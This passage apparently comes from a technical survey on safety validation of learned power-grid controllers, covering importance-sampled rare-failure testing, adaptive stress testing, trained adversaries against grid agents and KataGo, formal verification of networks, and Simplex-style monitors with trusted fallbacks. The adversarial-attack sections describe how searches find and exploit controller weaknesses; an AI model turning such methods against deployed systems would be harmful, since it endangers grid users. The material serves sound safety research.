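where g measures how dangerous the starting condition x is and h measures how weak the agent θ is. If an early agent fails 1,000 times as often as the finished one, it supplies examples for learning g 1,000 times as fast. It does not matter if the network gets h wrong, because h scales every prediction equally and so changes neither the ranking of the conditions nor the final estimate.

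A controller whose weaknesses change during training would violate this assumption. On simulated grids, untrained controllers often cause collapses by switching equipment needlessly. A mature controller may have stopped doing this and fail only when, say, two particular lines are out on a windy night. A predictor trained on the early collapses would pick the wrong hours to test. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is insufficient if the final agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones. They suggest also running random tests and relying on those if they produce several failures. This takes at most twice as much testing as random testing alone, but it only helps when failures are common enough for random tests to find.

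The researchers confirmed their estimates for the humanoid with 20 million random episodes, which was feasible because the true failure rate was about 10⁻⁵. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, engineers would have to rely on the guided estimate without this check.

### Rare crashes and rare cascades

Many failures depend on later events, not only on dangerous starting conditions. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues tested a self-driving car in simulated traffic. The surrounding cars mostly drove as recorded human drivers do, but at selected moments one of them made a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in, with a probability that a neural network had learned. The researchers then used importance weights to convert the results into a crash rate for ordinary traffic.

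That network was difficult to train because almost all of the data came from uneventful driving, which is also why a safe controller is difficult to train. Feng and colleagues discarded the more than 99% of time steps in which no crash was possible soon, and connected the remaining steps as if they were consecutive. In one comparison, a standard algorithm learned nothing from the full data but learned to cause crashes from the reduced data.

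On a simulated two-lane highway, the car crashed in 3.2 of every 1,000 tests in the hostile traffic and in about 1.6 of every 10 million in ordinary traffic. After weighting, the two sets of tests gave matching crash rates. Estimating the rate to within about 30% took 91,000 hostile tests on average, or 190 million ordinary ones. Crashes were 20,000 times more frequent in the hostile traffic, but the number of tests needed fell only about 2,100-fold, because crashes with unequal weights are less informative than the same number with equal weights.

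Feng and colleagues also found that producing more crashes can make the estimated crash rate less accurate. When they collected training data using the hostile policy while it was still being trained, crashes became steadily more frequent, but tests in the resulting traffic underestimated the true crash rate. They avoided this by collecting the data with a fixed policy. They also drove a real car among simulated vehicles on two test tracks and reached the same precision after 156 and 117 tests.

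Importance sampling also works on cascades. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Towards High-Efficiency Cascading Outage Simulation and Analysis in Power Systems*, divided a cascade into stages. Each component's probability of failing at a given stage depends on the state of the grid after the previous one. They multiplied these probabilities by 1.5 and weighted the results to correct for the change. A cascade of 27 outages then appears about 1.5²⁷, or 57,000, times as often as it would with the original probabilities.

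In 50,000 ordinary simulations of a 300-bus test grid, no cascade cut off more than 1,000 MW. With the raised probabilities, 2,000 simulations produced losses of up to 1,400 MW, which had an estimated probability of nearly 10⁻⁸. The method also worked on a model of a Chinese provincial grid with 1,792 lines and transformers, where 2,000 ordinary simulations produced no usable examples of losses above 4,000 MW.

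Doubling the outage probabilities instead produced losses above 2,000 MW on the test grid, which had an estimated probability of about 10⁻¹⁶, but it made the estimates for small blackouts less precise. A probability that small is far below any realistic chance that the model is wrong. Guo and colleagues' simulations did not include a learned controller, although one could act between stages without changing the method.

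### Looking for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure. Almost any system can fail if events are improbable enough. An oncoming car can always swerve into a driver's lane at the last moment, for example, and a search that returns thousands of such cases is of little use to an engineer. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is on a collision course.

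The search is a reinforcement learning problem in which the learner controls the simulator's random events, which here were the pilots' manoeuvres before they responded to an instruction. At each step, the learner's reward is the logarithm of the probability of the event it chose, so the rewards add up to the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence. At the end, it receives a large bonus for a near-collision (less than 500 feet apart horizontally and 100 feet vertically) or a penalty equal to the distance by which the aircraft missed each other. Because the penalty shrinks as the aircraft pass closer together, the learner can measure its progress before it has caused a failure.

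Lee and colleagues searched 100 two-aircraft encounters and found near-collisions in 18. Random sampling with the same computing time found none. In several of the 18, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot takes to respond, so an instruction that was correct when issued steered them toward each other. In a separate search of three-aircraft encounters, all three aircraft sometimes received the same instruction to climb, because the collision-avoidance system coordinates aircraft in pairs. The developers already knew of this flaw and were working on it.

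The method can also compare a new system with the one it replaces. In large simulated datasets, ACAS X had 17% to 54% fewer near-collisions than its predecessor, TCAS. Lee and colleagues ran both systems through 2,700 encounters and rewarded the learner for finding sequences in which one failed and the other did not. They kept the ten best sequences from each encounter, 27,000 in all. ACAS X alone failed in 28 of them. When they reversed the roles, TCAS alone failed in 39. A system that is safer overall can therefore still fail in situations that its predecessor handled. Some of the ACAS X failures occurred because it issues warnings later to avoid false alarms.

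This kind of search would suit grid operators who worry that a learned controller will cause a blackout that their present procedures would have prevented. But it would need to simulate the human operators, whose judgement in an emergency is harder to reproduce than the logic of TCAS. Finding the most likely failure also does not give a failure rate, because many less likely sequences may together carry more risk.

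### Attacks on grid controllers

In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) searched for failures in leading agents from the L2RPN contests. They trained an adversary to reduce an agent's reward by choosing a line to disconnect, at most once every 50 steps, based on the grid's state. The adversary could attack only about a sixth of the lines, and lines whose loss caused an immediate blackout were excluded.

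The two 2020 winners, KAIST and PARL, ran on different versions of a 36-substation grid, in scenarios of 864 steps (three days). The table shows the average number of steps they survived.

| Agent | No attacks | Random outages | Trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST | 738 | 55 | 35 |
| PARL | 864 | 104 | 7 |

PARL completed every scenario without attacks but lasted only 35 minutes against the adversary. For KAIST, random outages were nearly as destructive as those the adversary chose, so finding its weakness hardly required a targeted search. In most runs, the adversary needed to disconnect only one line, so an engineer could have found many of these failures by simulating the loss of each line at each step, as Omnes and colleagues did for their N-1 score.

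Several agents shared some weaknesses. An adversary trained against KAIST also reduced the survival of NANYANG, another contest agent, from 451 steps to 98. This suggests that the adversary had learned which lines matter to the grid and was not just exploiting quirks of one agent. It also supports the concern that separately trained controllers would fail together.

Searches can also target the controller's measurements. In *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*, Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021) repeatedly queried learned controllers to find the small input changes that would most affect their decisions. In a voltage-control task, errors of at most 5% in reported demand and renewable output led to unsafe conditions, with deviations more than three times as large as under a conventional controller based on a model of the grid. Chen and colleagues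 treat these errors as the work of an attacker but note that they also represent the worst possible measurement noise. The result shows that the controller is fragile, but it can't be used to estimate how often the controller would fail, because random noise would rarely combine in such a damaging way.

Pan and colleagues then trained the KAIST agent further while their adversary attacked it. Its average survival under attack rose from 46 steps to 333, still little more than a day, and without attacks it completed all ten test scenarios. They kept the adversary fixed during this training and left alternately training the two against each other to future work, so they did not establish how the retrained agent would fare against an adversary that had adapted to it.

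### What happened in Go

Researchers have tested such repairs more thoroughly in the board game Go, where the best programs play far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program. Their best opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It lost to human amateurs, but it could lure KataGo into an unusual position that KataGo misjudged badly. Human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help.

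KataGo had learned by playing against itself, but this had not exposed the weakness. The attack still worked more than half the time when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move. Wang and colleagues had previously found a different weakness and fixed it with a hand-written rule. They found this one by searching again, against the repaired program. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes three further attempts at repair. One defended program withstood the original attack, but researchers then adapted the opponent with 8% of the computing power used for the defence. The adapted opponent won with a slight variation on its old strategy.

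A power grid usually has no opponent pushing it towards the controller's weak points, so these win rates do not predict how often a grid controller would fail. But they show that a system can perform extremely well on average and still have serious failures that a search can easily find. They also suggest that engineers who repair a controller should run a new search against the repaired version, instead of only repeating the attacks that prompted the repair.

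### Forecasting from near misses

All of these searches have to make the controller fail, which is harmless in a simulator but not on real equipment. An alternative is to measure how close each test came to failure and extrapolate. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, build on a method that Jones and colleagues proposed in 2025 for language models. Each test receives a risk score, and S(τ) is the share of tests with a score above τ. For high scores, the method assumes that

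log S(τ) ≈ aτ + b

and fits this straight line to the highest scores, typically the top ten.

Suppose an engineer simulates 1,000 days and records the highest line loading on each. This peak exceeds 80% of the limit on one day in 10, 90% on one day in 100 and 100% on one day in 1,000. The level rises by 10 percentage points each time the days become ten times rarer, so the forecast for one day in 100,000 is 120%.

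Such a forecast is too low if a rare kind of case occurs in service but was missing from the test. Schwarzer and Niekum found this with real user prompts when they forecast how likely a language model's worst response was to begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried.

If common cases reveal little about rare ones, a better forecasting formula will not help. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore changed the model being tested. During training, they repeatedly divided the cases into a small test set and a large set that represented deployment, forecast the worst scores in the large set from the small one, and adjusted the model to reduce the forecast error. In one experiment, an agent had to cross a grid of squares without stepping on traps. Only about 0.15% of layouts had traps, so a test set of 96 layouts usually included none with traps, while the deployment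 set of 1,920 included about three.

The new training method cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 14, while ordinary training, which simply teaches the agent to earn more reward, cut it by a factor of 15. The new method did better only after a further statistical correction, when it cut the error by a factor of 52, compared with 26 for ordinary training. It also left the agent safer in its worst cases than ordinary training did.

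Because a model can become more predictable by becoming worse, Schwarzer and Niekum ignored any adjustment that would directly raise a risk score. In an experiment with a language model that was supposed to keep a password secret, they left this rule out and kept the division of the training cases fixed. The forecast became more accurate, but the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5.

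For a grid controller, this approach would need training scenarios that include the rare conditions, so it could not prepare the controller for a kind of fault that nobody has thought to simulate. It might be useful where engineers can generate many rare conditions during development but have to approve each new version or region after a short test.

### When a search finds nothing

If a search finds no failures, either the controller has none or the search missed them. Lee and colleagues could not tell which was true for the 82 encounters in which their search found no near-collision. The search did miss failures in a test by Uesato and colleagues, who restarted five humanoid agents from every posture that had caused a fall during training. One agent never fell from these postures because it had learned to handle them, but it still fell from others.

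Counting repeats, as Rezaei and colleagues did, gives some idea of how many failures remain, but only among those the search can find. None of these methods can find a failure that the simulator leaves out. Lee and colleagues assumed perfect sensors and pilots who always obeyed after a fixed delay, so their search could not find a collision caused by a faulty altitude reading. Feng and colleagues varied the traffic and the shape of the road, but not the weather. A simulator can also make a failure seem more likely than it is. Some of the near-collisions that Lee and colleagues found involved sudden manoeuvres that real pilots would probably avoid, because they would already have received a traffic alert that the simulator did not model.

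Estimates of failure rates also depend on the assumed frequency of each condition. If storms in the earlier example affect one hour in 200 instead of one in 1,000, the true failure rate is five times the estimate, and more tests with the same weights will not reveal the error. This mistake is easy to correct, because the engineer can recalculate the weights from new weather data and apply them to the old results.

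An exhaustive check can rule out further failures only within a finite list of cases. Rezaei and colleagues simulated every pair of outages, so they know that their model of the Polish grid has exactly 540 dangerous pairs in the state they chose. A learned controller also responds to demand, line flows and generator output, which vary continuously, so no list of simulations can include every state it might encounter.

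## Proofs about trained networks, safety filters and fallback controllers

A mathematical proof can cover every input in a continuous range. Engineers can try to prove that the trained network always behaves acceptably, or they can skip the proof and add simpler components that overrule the network when necessary. Proofs about networks have become much more practical since 2017, but most proofs for power systems cover single decisions in a narrow range of conditions. Overruling the network avoids that restriction, but it requires a good model of the grid and a safe fallback.

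### Proving a property for every input

Formal verification of a trained network checks whether its output has a required property for every input in a given region. A verification tool may prove the property, find an input that violates it (a counterexample) or run out of time.

Most of the networks these tools handle consist of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

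Suppose a tiny network decides how much power a battery should absorb or release to correct the flow on a line. Its input x is the deviation from the planned flow, between −10 and 10 MW. It has two neurons and adds their outputs:

h₁ = max(0, x)
h₂ = max(0, −x)
y = h₁ + h₂

The battery can handle 15 MW, so the engineers want a proof that y never exceeds 15. The simplest method, interval bounds, passes the range of possible values through the network one layer at a time:

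1. Both x and −x lie between −10 and 10.
2. The neurons replace negative values with zero, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 10.
3. Their sum y therefore lies between 0 and 20.

Because 20 is more than 15, this does not prove the property, but it does not refute it either. The bound is loose because the calculation lets both neurons reach 10 at once, although one of them is always zero. The tool can tighten the bound by splitting the region at x = 0. For x between 0 and 10, h₂ is zero and y is at most 10. For x between −10 and 0, h₁ is zero and y is also at most 10. The two halves cover the whole region, so the property holds for every input in the region. If the engineers had asked for a limit of 8 MW, the tool would have returned a counterexample such as x = 9.

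Two short calculations were enough to cover infinitely many inputs. But in a larger network, each neuron that might be on or off can double the number of cases. With 300 such neurons there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verification tools therefore compute tighter bounds than plain intervals and split the problem into cases only where they have to.

### From 300 neurons to millions of parameters

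*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known early success. It verified 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLU neurons, took in the speeds and courses of two aircraft, and advised either a turn or no action. The paper proved, for example, that the networks always advise no action if the other aircraft is far enough away, and always advise a turn if it is close and on a collision course.

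Earlier specialised tools could handle only networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Reluplex extended a standard algorithm for linear equations and inequalities so that it could postpone, and often avoid, deciding whether each neuron was on or off. Verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is still NP-complete, so some queries will probably always take too long.

The original ACAS Xu queries took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools solved all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per query. The table shows the results of the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, on some of the competition's problems.

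| Networks | Parameters in each | Queries | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Power-flow prediction | 4,000 to 680,000 | 69 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
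| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 80 | 68 | 12 | 0 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The tool proved every property of a network with 138 million parameters but failed on more than a third of the queries about transformers with fewer than 80,000. In some of the queries about the large network, only one pixel could change, while the designers of the transformer problems had removed the queries that a simple method could prove. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the networks in the previous year's contest covered the same range of sizes. A typical grid controller would fit within that range, so whether a proof is feasible depends more on the input region and the property than on the network's size.

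Verification tools can also be wrong. The 2026 organisers penalised incorrect answers, including missing or invalid counterexamples. α,β-CROWN had one penalty, NeuralSAT had 94, and an early prototype called Agate had 955, partly because of a late bug in how it reported counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, came second overall and had no penalties.

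False proofs are harder to detect than false counterexamples, which anyone can check by running the network. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, 77 more than the winner. The proofs may have been correct, but few of those queries had counterexamples that could have exposed a mistake. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check. Many of the verification algorithms also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a property proved by a tiny margin could fail in operation.

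### Guarantees for power-system networks

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, brought these methods to power systems. Their networks classified grid states as safe or unsafe, based on the N-1 criterion and on whether small disturbances die out, but did not control the grid. The test systems had up to 162 buses.

They turned each network into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Let a be the weighted sum entering a neuron, known to lie between a negative number L and a positive number U, and let z be the neuron's output. A variable r, which must be 0 or 1, records whether the neuron is on:

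z ≥ a
z ≥ 0
z ≤ a − L(1 − r)
z ≤ U r

If r is 1, these inequalities force z to equal a. If r is 0, they force z to be zero. The program therefore reproduces the network exactly, and a solver can search it for the worst input. Around a known safe state x₀, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis minimised

y_safe − y_unsafe, over all x within a distance ε of x₀

where the network labels a state safe if y_safe is the larger output. If the minimum is positive, the network calls every state in that region safe. Whether the states really are safe is a separate question, which engineers have to answer with a conventional model of the grid.

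A year later, in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) studied networks that choose the output of power plants, which is closer to what a grid controller does. They calculated how badly a network could violate the grid's limits anywhere in a region of possible demand. The proven worst cases were up to ten times as bad as those found by sampling, and they lay at the edges of the region on which the network had been trained. Training on a wider region than the guarantee had to cover made the worst cases milder. An operator could apply this directly by training the controller on more extreme demand than anyone expects it to meet.

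The difference between average and worst-case results can be larger still. *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (2025) reports that networks that choose power-plant outputs can come within 1% of the best possible cost on average, while their worst case is orders of magnitude further away. The paper argues against using such worst cases to decide whether to adopt a network, because they make it look worse than it is. This objection has some merit, since the worst input in a region may be a pattern of demand that never occurs, such as every second town using far more power than usual while its neighbours use far less. The designers of the power-flow problems in the competition acknowledge that their variations in demand do not exactly follow physical laws. But unless the engineers can show that the bad input is impossible, or at least extremely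 rare, the counterexample is a reason for concern. They can also add realistic restrictions to the region and run the query again.

Exact methods like the mixed-integer program scale poorly. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) describes them as usually restricted to networks of moderate size and linear constraints, and instead builds worst-case guarantees into training. Tools based on faster bounds can now handle some nonlinear problems. One of them, α,β-CROWN, settled 68 of the 69 queries in the competition's power-flow problems. These problems include the sines, cosines and squares of the alternating-current equations, and the task is to determine whether a network's predictions could violate power balance or the limits on lines, generators and voltages by more than a set tolerance.

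But each query covers only variations around one pattern of demand. The smallest of these networks has 22 inputs. If each proof allowed every input to vary by 1% either way, covering variations of 10% either way would take 10²² proofs. A guarantee for a whole year of operation would need proofs that succeed on much larger input regions, where bounds are looser and counterexamples more likely.

### What such a proof leaves out

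Suppose a tool proves that a network's choices keep every line within its limit whenever demand is within 5% of the forecast. The proof assumes a particular grid topology and a particular impedance and limit for each line. If a maintenance crew has disconnected a line, or a hot, windless day has lowered the real limits, the proof no longer applies to the actual grid. It also doesn't cover voltage or the loss of a line unless the engineers included these in the property. A faulty sensor could also give the network a plausible reading inside the proven region while the grid's actual state was outside it.

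The power-flow queries also cover only one decision at a time, but a controller's decisions affect the conditions it will face later. To prove something about a whole day of operation, the tool would need a model of how the grid changes as well as the trained network, and this can quickly become too complicated. *Closing the Loop* (2022) examines a planned wind-power hub in the North Sea and finds the full model of its dynamics intractable for global worst-case guarantees, even though that model was available for training.

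The drone problem in the table does cover behaviour over time, since it requires proving that the controller brings the drone back towards a stable position. But the problem has only six inputs. Its designers also replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small neural network trained to approximate them, so any proof applies only to the approximation.

Retraining is less of a problem for proofs than for testing, because engineers can run the same verification query on the new network. If the query succeeds, the guarantee is as strong as before.

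In *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (2025), Dalrymple proposes combining proof with monitoring through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million British research programme. An AI system would produce both a controller and a proof that the controller stays within stated limits, and a separate program would check the proof before anyone used the controller. Monitors would then check that the grid still matched the mathematical model, since the guarantee holds only while it does. If they found a mismatch, something else would have to take over. In 2025 this was a plan, and the researchers were still developing the mathematical languages it needed.

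### An untrusted controller with a trusted fallback

The Simplex architecture is a design for exactly that situation. It combines an advanced controller that nobody has to trust, a simpler fallback controller that engineers do trust, and a monitor that decides which of them is in charge. The monitor needs to check only the action proposed in the present state, and not every action the network might choose in every state. On a grid with a decision every five minutes, one cycle could run as follows:

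1. The monitor collects the latest measurements and checks that they are consistent with each other and with its model of the grid.
2. The learned controller proposes an action.
3. The monitor simulates the action, together with the disturbances that might occur before the next decision.
4. It checks whether the fallback could keep the grid within its limits from each of the resulting states.
5. If it could, the monitor carries out the proposed action. Otherwise it discards the proposal and lets the fallback act immediately.

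The fourth step matters most, because a grid can be within all its limits when the fallback can no longer keep it there. Suppose a line has a limit of 100 MW and rising demand adds 4 MW to its flow in each five-minute step. The fallback is a reserve power plant near the city. It takes 15 minutes to start and then reduces the flow by 10 MW per step, or a net 6 MW given the growth in demand. The learned controller does nothing to reduce the flow. The table compares a monitor that only checks whether the next flow is within the limit with one that checks whether the fallback could still keep it there.

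| Time | Flow with limit check | Flow with recovery check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 min | 84 MW | 84 MW |
| 5 min | 88 MW | 88 MW, reserve ordered |
| 10 min | 92 MW | 92 MW |
| 15 min | 96 MW | 96 MW |
| 20 min | 100 MW, reserve ordered | 100 MW |
| 25 min | 104 MW | 94 MW |
| 30 min | 108 MW | 88 MW |
| 35 min | 112 MW | 88 MW |
| 40 min | 106 MW | 88 MW |

The limit check does not trigger until the flow reaches 100 MW. By then, no action can prevent the line from spending four steps in a row over its limit, and in the multi-agent version of the grid benchmark the simulator would disconnect it. The recovery check triggers the order for the reserve 15 minutes earlier, when the flow is still 12 MW below the limit, and the flow never exceeds the limit.

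The general rule is a recoverability condition. Let R be a set of states with two properties: every state in R is within the limits, and if the fallback acts in any state in R, the next state is also in R, whatever disturbance occurs from a stated list W. The monitor accepts an action a in state s only if

f(s, a, w) is in R for every disturbance w in W

where f is the model that predicts the next state. If the grid starts in R, it stays there. Either the monitor accepts an action that leads to another state in R, or the fallback acts and does the same. The state has to include orders already given, so 92 MW is recoverable if the reserve is already starting but not if nobody has ordered it.

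This argument makes no assumption about the learned controller, so the grid would stay within its limits even if the controller were badly trained or broken. The guarantee depends instead on the model f, the list W, the measurements and the fallback. The European definition of a grid's normal state already uses a similar idea, since it takes into account the remedies available after a loss.

Finding a fallback is harder for a grid than for many other systems. Operators can often shut down a chemical process safely, but shutting down a grid causes the blackout that grid operators are trying to prevent. The fallback might be a conventional optimisation program, a set of prepared redispatch orders or a human operator, who would need enough time to understand the situation. A learned controller can also make the fallback less capable, so the monitor has to check for this too. For example, the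 controller might switch equipment that then stays locked for a while, or drain a battery the fallback would have needed.

### Safety filters and control barrier functions

A safety filter replaces individual actions and does not necessarily hand control to another controller. In *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2024) distinguish methods that can guarantee hard limits from methods that only encourage a controller to respect them. The first group includes filters that block actions or move them to the nearest permitted one, as well as designs based on Lyapunov functions, explained below. The second includes the multiplier λ, which failed to keep simulated grids safe in *RL2Grid*. Even the guarantees hold only in theory, because the real system differs from the model. Su and colleagues also point out that it is easy to limit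 an action but difficult to ensure that the next state is acceptable, because grids respond nonlinearly.

A control barrier function gives the filter a numerical measure of how much room is left. It is a function h(s) that is positive or zero in acceptable states and negative elsewhere. For decisions at separate time steps, the filter requires

h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) h(present state)

where α is a number above 0 and at most 1. If the proposed action fails this test, the filter picks the action closest to it that passes. As long as h starts at zero or above, it can never become negative.

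For the 100 MW line, a natural choice is h = 100 − flow. A small α makes the controller slow down earlier. At 80 MW, h is 20. If α is 0.25, h must be at least 15 at the next step, so the flow may rise to 85 MW, then to 88.75 MW, and so on in smaller and smaller steps. If α is 1, the flow may reach 100 MW in one step, and the rule is the same as the simple limit check.

However, this guarantee requires that some available action always passes the test. With the slow reserve plant, no action passes at 88 MW, because the rule allows the next flow to be at most 91 MW and the flow will reach 92 MW whichever action is chosen. A valid barrier function would have to account for the 15-minute delay, so engineers would still have to work out which states are recoverable, as with R. Topology actions, such as opening a breaker, may have no slightly milder version, so the nearest permitted action could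 have quite a different effect.

Researchers can also train a network to serve as the barrier function and then verify it. The 2026 competition included 12 such problems, drawn from small control tasks with two to six state variables. A tool had to determine whether, for every state within the stated bounds, the barrier function permitted only acceptable states and the system would stay within the permitted set. The best tools solved all 12, proving six barrier functions correct and six wrong. It is encouraging that proofs about behaviour over time are possible, but a test grid with 118 substations has hundreds of variables, far more than any of these tasks.

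### Controllers that are stable by construction

Some designs build the guarantee into the network's structure, so it holds for any choice of weights. They usually do this with a Lyapunov function, which measures how far the system is from its target and must decrease until the system reaches it.

The control of grid frequency gives a simple example. Let ω be the deviation from the normal frequency and u(ω) the power that a learned controller takes out of the grid in response. In the simplest model,

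M dω/dt = −Dω − u(ω)

where M is the inertia of the spinning generators and D is a positive number that describes natural damping. Take V = ½Mω² as the Lyapunov function. It changes at the rate

dV/dt = −Dω² − ω u(ω)

If u always has the same sign as ω, neither term can be positive, so V falls until the frequency is back to normal. An engineer can guarantee the matching sign by defining u(ω) = ω k(ω), where k is a neural network whose output cannot be negative. The engineer can then train k in any way that saves money or reduces battery wear. The controller would be stable before training, and retraining cannot make it unstable.

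That result is strong, but it holds only for this model. If the battery responds with a delay, a large k can make the frequency swing back and forth instead of settling. The equation contains no voltages, line limits or protection relays, so the frequency may return to normal while a line overloads. The result also applies only to the fast automatic layer of control. A controller that switches lines or splits substations changes the equations, and finding one Lyapunov function that works for thousands of possible topologies is much harder.

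### A filter on a simulated grid

For topology control, researchers have mostly used filters that simulate each action before the controller carries it out. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested one in Grid2Op. The controller could do nothing or disconnect a single line. The filter simulated each proposed action one step ahead and replaced it with doing nothing if any line would exceed 98% of its limit. Malik also tested the same filter with a hierarchical controller, in which a learned policy chose among actions selected beforehand as safe.

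Episodes on the 14-substation grid lasted at most 200 steps, or nearly 17 hours. Malik ran 30 of them in ordinary conditions and 20 with a forced line outage.

| Controller | Conditions | Average steps survived | Average peak line loading | Actions blocked per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, no filter | ordinary | 164 | 92% | none |
| Learned, with filter | ordinary | 188 | 89% | not reported |
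| Learned, no filter | forced outage | 50 | 121% | none |
| Learned, with filter | forced outage | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Hierarchical, with filter | forced outage | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

After a forced outage, the learned controller lasted about four hours on average without the filter and about 13 hours with it.

Malik goes further and describes safety as an invariant, a condition that holds at every step regardless of how good the policy is or what it was trained on, but the results contradict this. With the filter in place, peak loading after an outage averaged 114% of the limit, and some episodes ended early even in ordinary conditions. Survival also depended heavily on the policy. In ordinary conditions, episodes lasted 188 steps with the learned controller and the filter, but only 102 with random actions screened for safety.

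The filter's design explains why. After an outage, a line may be overloaded whatever the controller does next, and the filter can only replace a rejected action with doing nothing. That is a good choice on a healthy grid but does not relieve an overload. The main text describes a search for the nearest safe action, which might work better, but the implementation appendix lists doing nothing as the replacement. The filter also does not check whether the grid can recover from the next state, so it resembles the limit check in the table above. Malik acknowledges that looking one step ahead may miss overloads that spread later, and suggests longer simulations as future work.

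The hierarchical controller's perfect score is more impressive, but the filter may have contributed little to it, since it blocked only one action in every four episodes. Malik did not report how the hierarchical controller performed after forced outages without a filter, so the experiment cannot separate the filter's effect from the controller's. Twenty episodes without a collapse are also weak evidence, because by the rule of three the collapse rate could still be as high as about one episode in seven.

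Malik then moved the controllers to a larger, 59-line grid without retraining them. All of them survived every step, including the one with neither a filter nor a hierarchy. This is a good sign for transfer between grids, but it provides no evidence that the filter was needed there.

### Too cautious or too permissive

A filter that keeps enough room for recovery can cancel much of the gain expected from learning. Suppose operators currently run the 100 MW line at up to 85 MW, and a learned controller could safely run it at 97 MW most of the time. The recovery check in the earlier example intervenes at 88 MW, so it allows only 3 MW of the extra 12. Weakening the check would bring back the risk, but a faster fallback could raise the limit safely. If a battery could do the reserve plant's job from the next step, the filter could let the flow rise to the full 100 MW. In many cases, operators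 might gain more from improving the fallback than from improving the learned controller.

Frequent interventions also have a drawback. After forced outages, Malik's filter blocked about 15% of the learned controller's decisions. A controller trained without the filter may act poorly in the situations that result, because they did not occur in its training. Training with the filter on would help, although the controller might then depend on it.

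A permissive filter fails less obviously. Suppose three identical lines, each with a limit of 100 MW, carry 90 MW to a city. A controller disconnects one line, and the other two carry 45 MW each. It later disconnects another, and the last line carries all 90 MW. Malik's filter would accept both actions, since no line exceeds 98% of its limit, but a fault on the remaining line would now black out the city. The filter can also miss a slow cascade. If lines fail an hour apart, each new state may look acceptable one step ahead, even as the grid becomes less able to withstand another failure.

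Checking every action against the contingency list would stop the controller from disconnecting the second line. For each proposed action on the 118-substation grid, the check would simulate the fallback for an hour after each of the 186 possible line losses. At a tenth of a second per simulation, this would take a little under four minutes. One processor could just finish it between decisions, and many processors could check several actions at once. Checking every pair of line losses would take about 92 times as long.

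Forecasting further ahead also means allowing for more uncertainty. If demand could add up to 4 MW to the line's flow at every step, a filter that required the line to stay safe for an hour without intervention would have to keep 48 MW free. Relying on the fallback reduces this to 12 MW, which is the main practical advantage of checking for recovery instead of forecasting for longer.

All these checks depend on the model. Malik's filter and the contest agents that simulate actions first use the same simulator that determines the outcome, an advantage they would lose on a real grid. There, a threshold of 98% leaves room for the model to underestimate a line's flow by about 2%. If the model underestimated the flow by 5%, the filter could accept an action that put the line at 103% of its limit.

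The errors are also unlikely to be random. A controller trained in a simulator learns to choose actions that score well there, including some that score well only because the simulator is wrong. A filter that uses the same simulator will accept those actions for the same reason. Engineers could make this common-cause failure less likely by giving the filter a separately built model, preferably one that includes the voltage swings and protection relays that Grid2Op leaves out.

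## What investigations of real blackouts show about rare failures

Rapid voltage changes and protection relays, which Grid2Op leaves out, were central to the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. Investigators spent almost a year reconstructing it. Their findings and those on the North American blackout of 14 August 2003 are some of the best evidence of how a rare failure develops on a real grid. Neither blackout involved a learned controller, so any statement about what one would have done is an inference.

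### Spain and Portugal, 2025

On the spring day of the 2025 Iberian blackout, solar and wind output was normal for the season and voltages were mostly within bounds, according to *Anatomy of a Blackout*, Power Magazine's summary of the final report by a panel of 49 experts. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, published the report on 20 March 2026. Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, puts wind and solar at about 70% of Spain's generation, most of it in the south-west, where few conventional power stations were running. Only ten such stations in the whole country were supporting voltage, fewer than usual because of a fire at one plant. Another plant that the operator called on did not connect in time.

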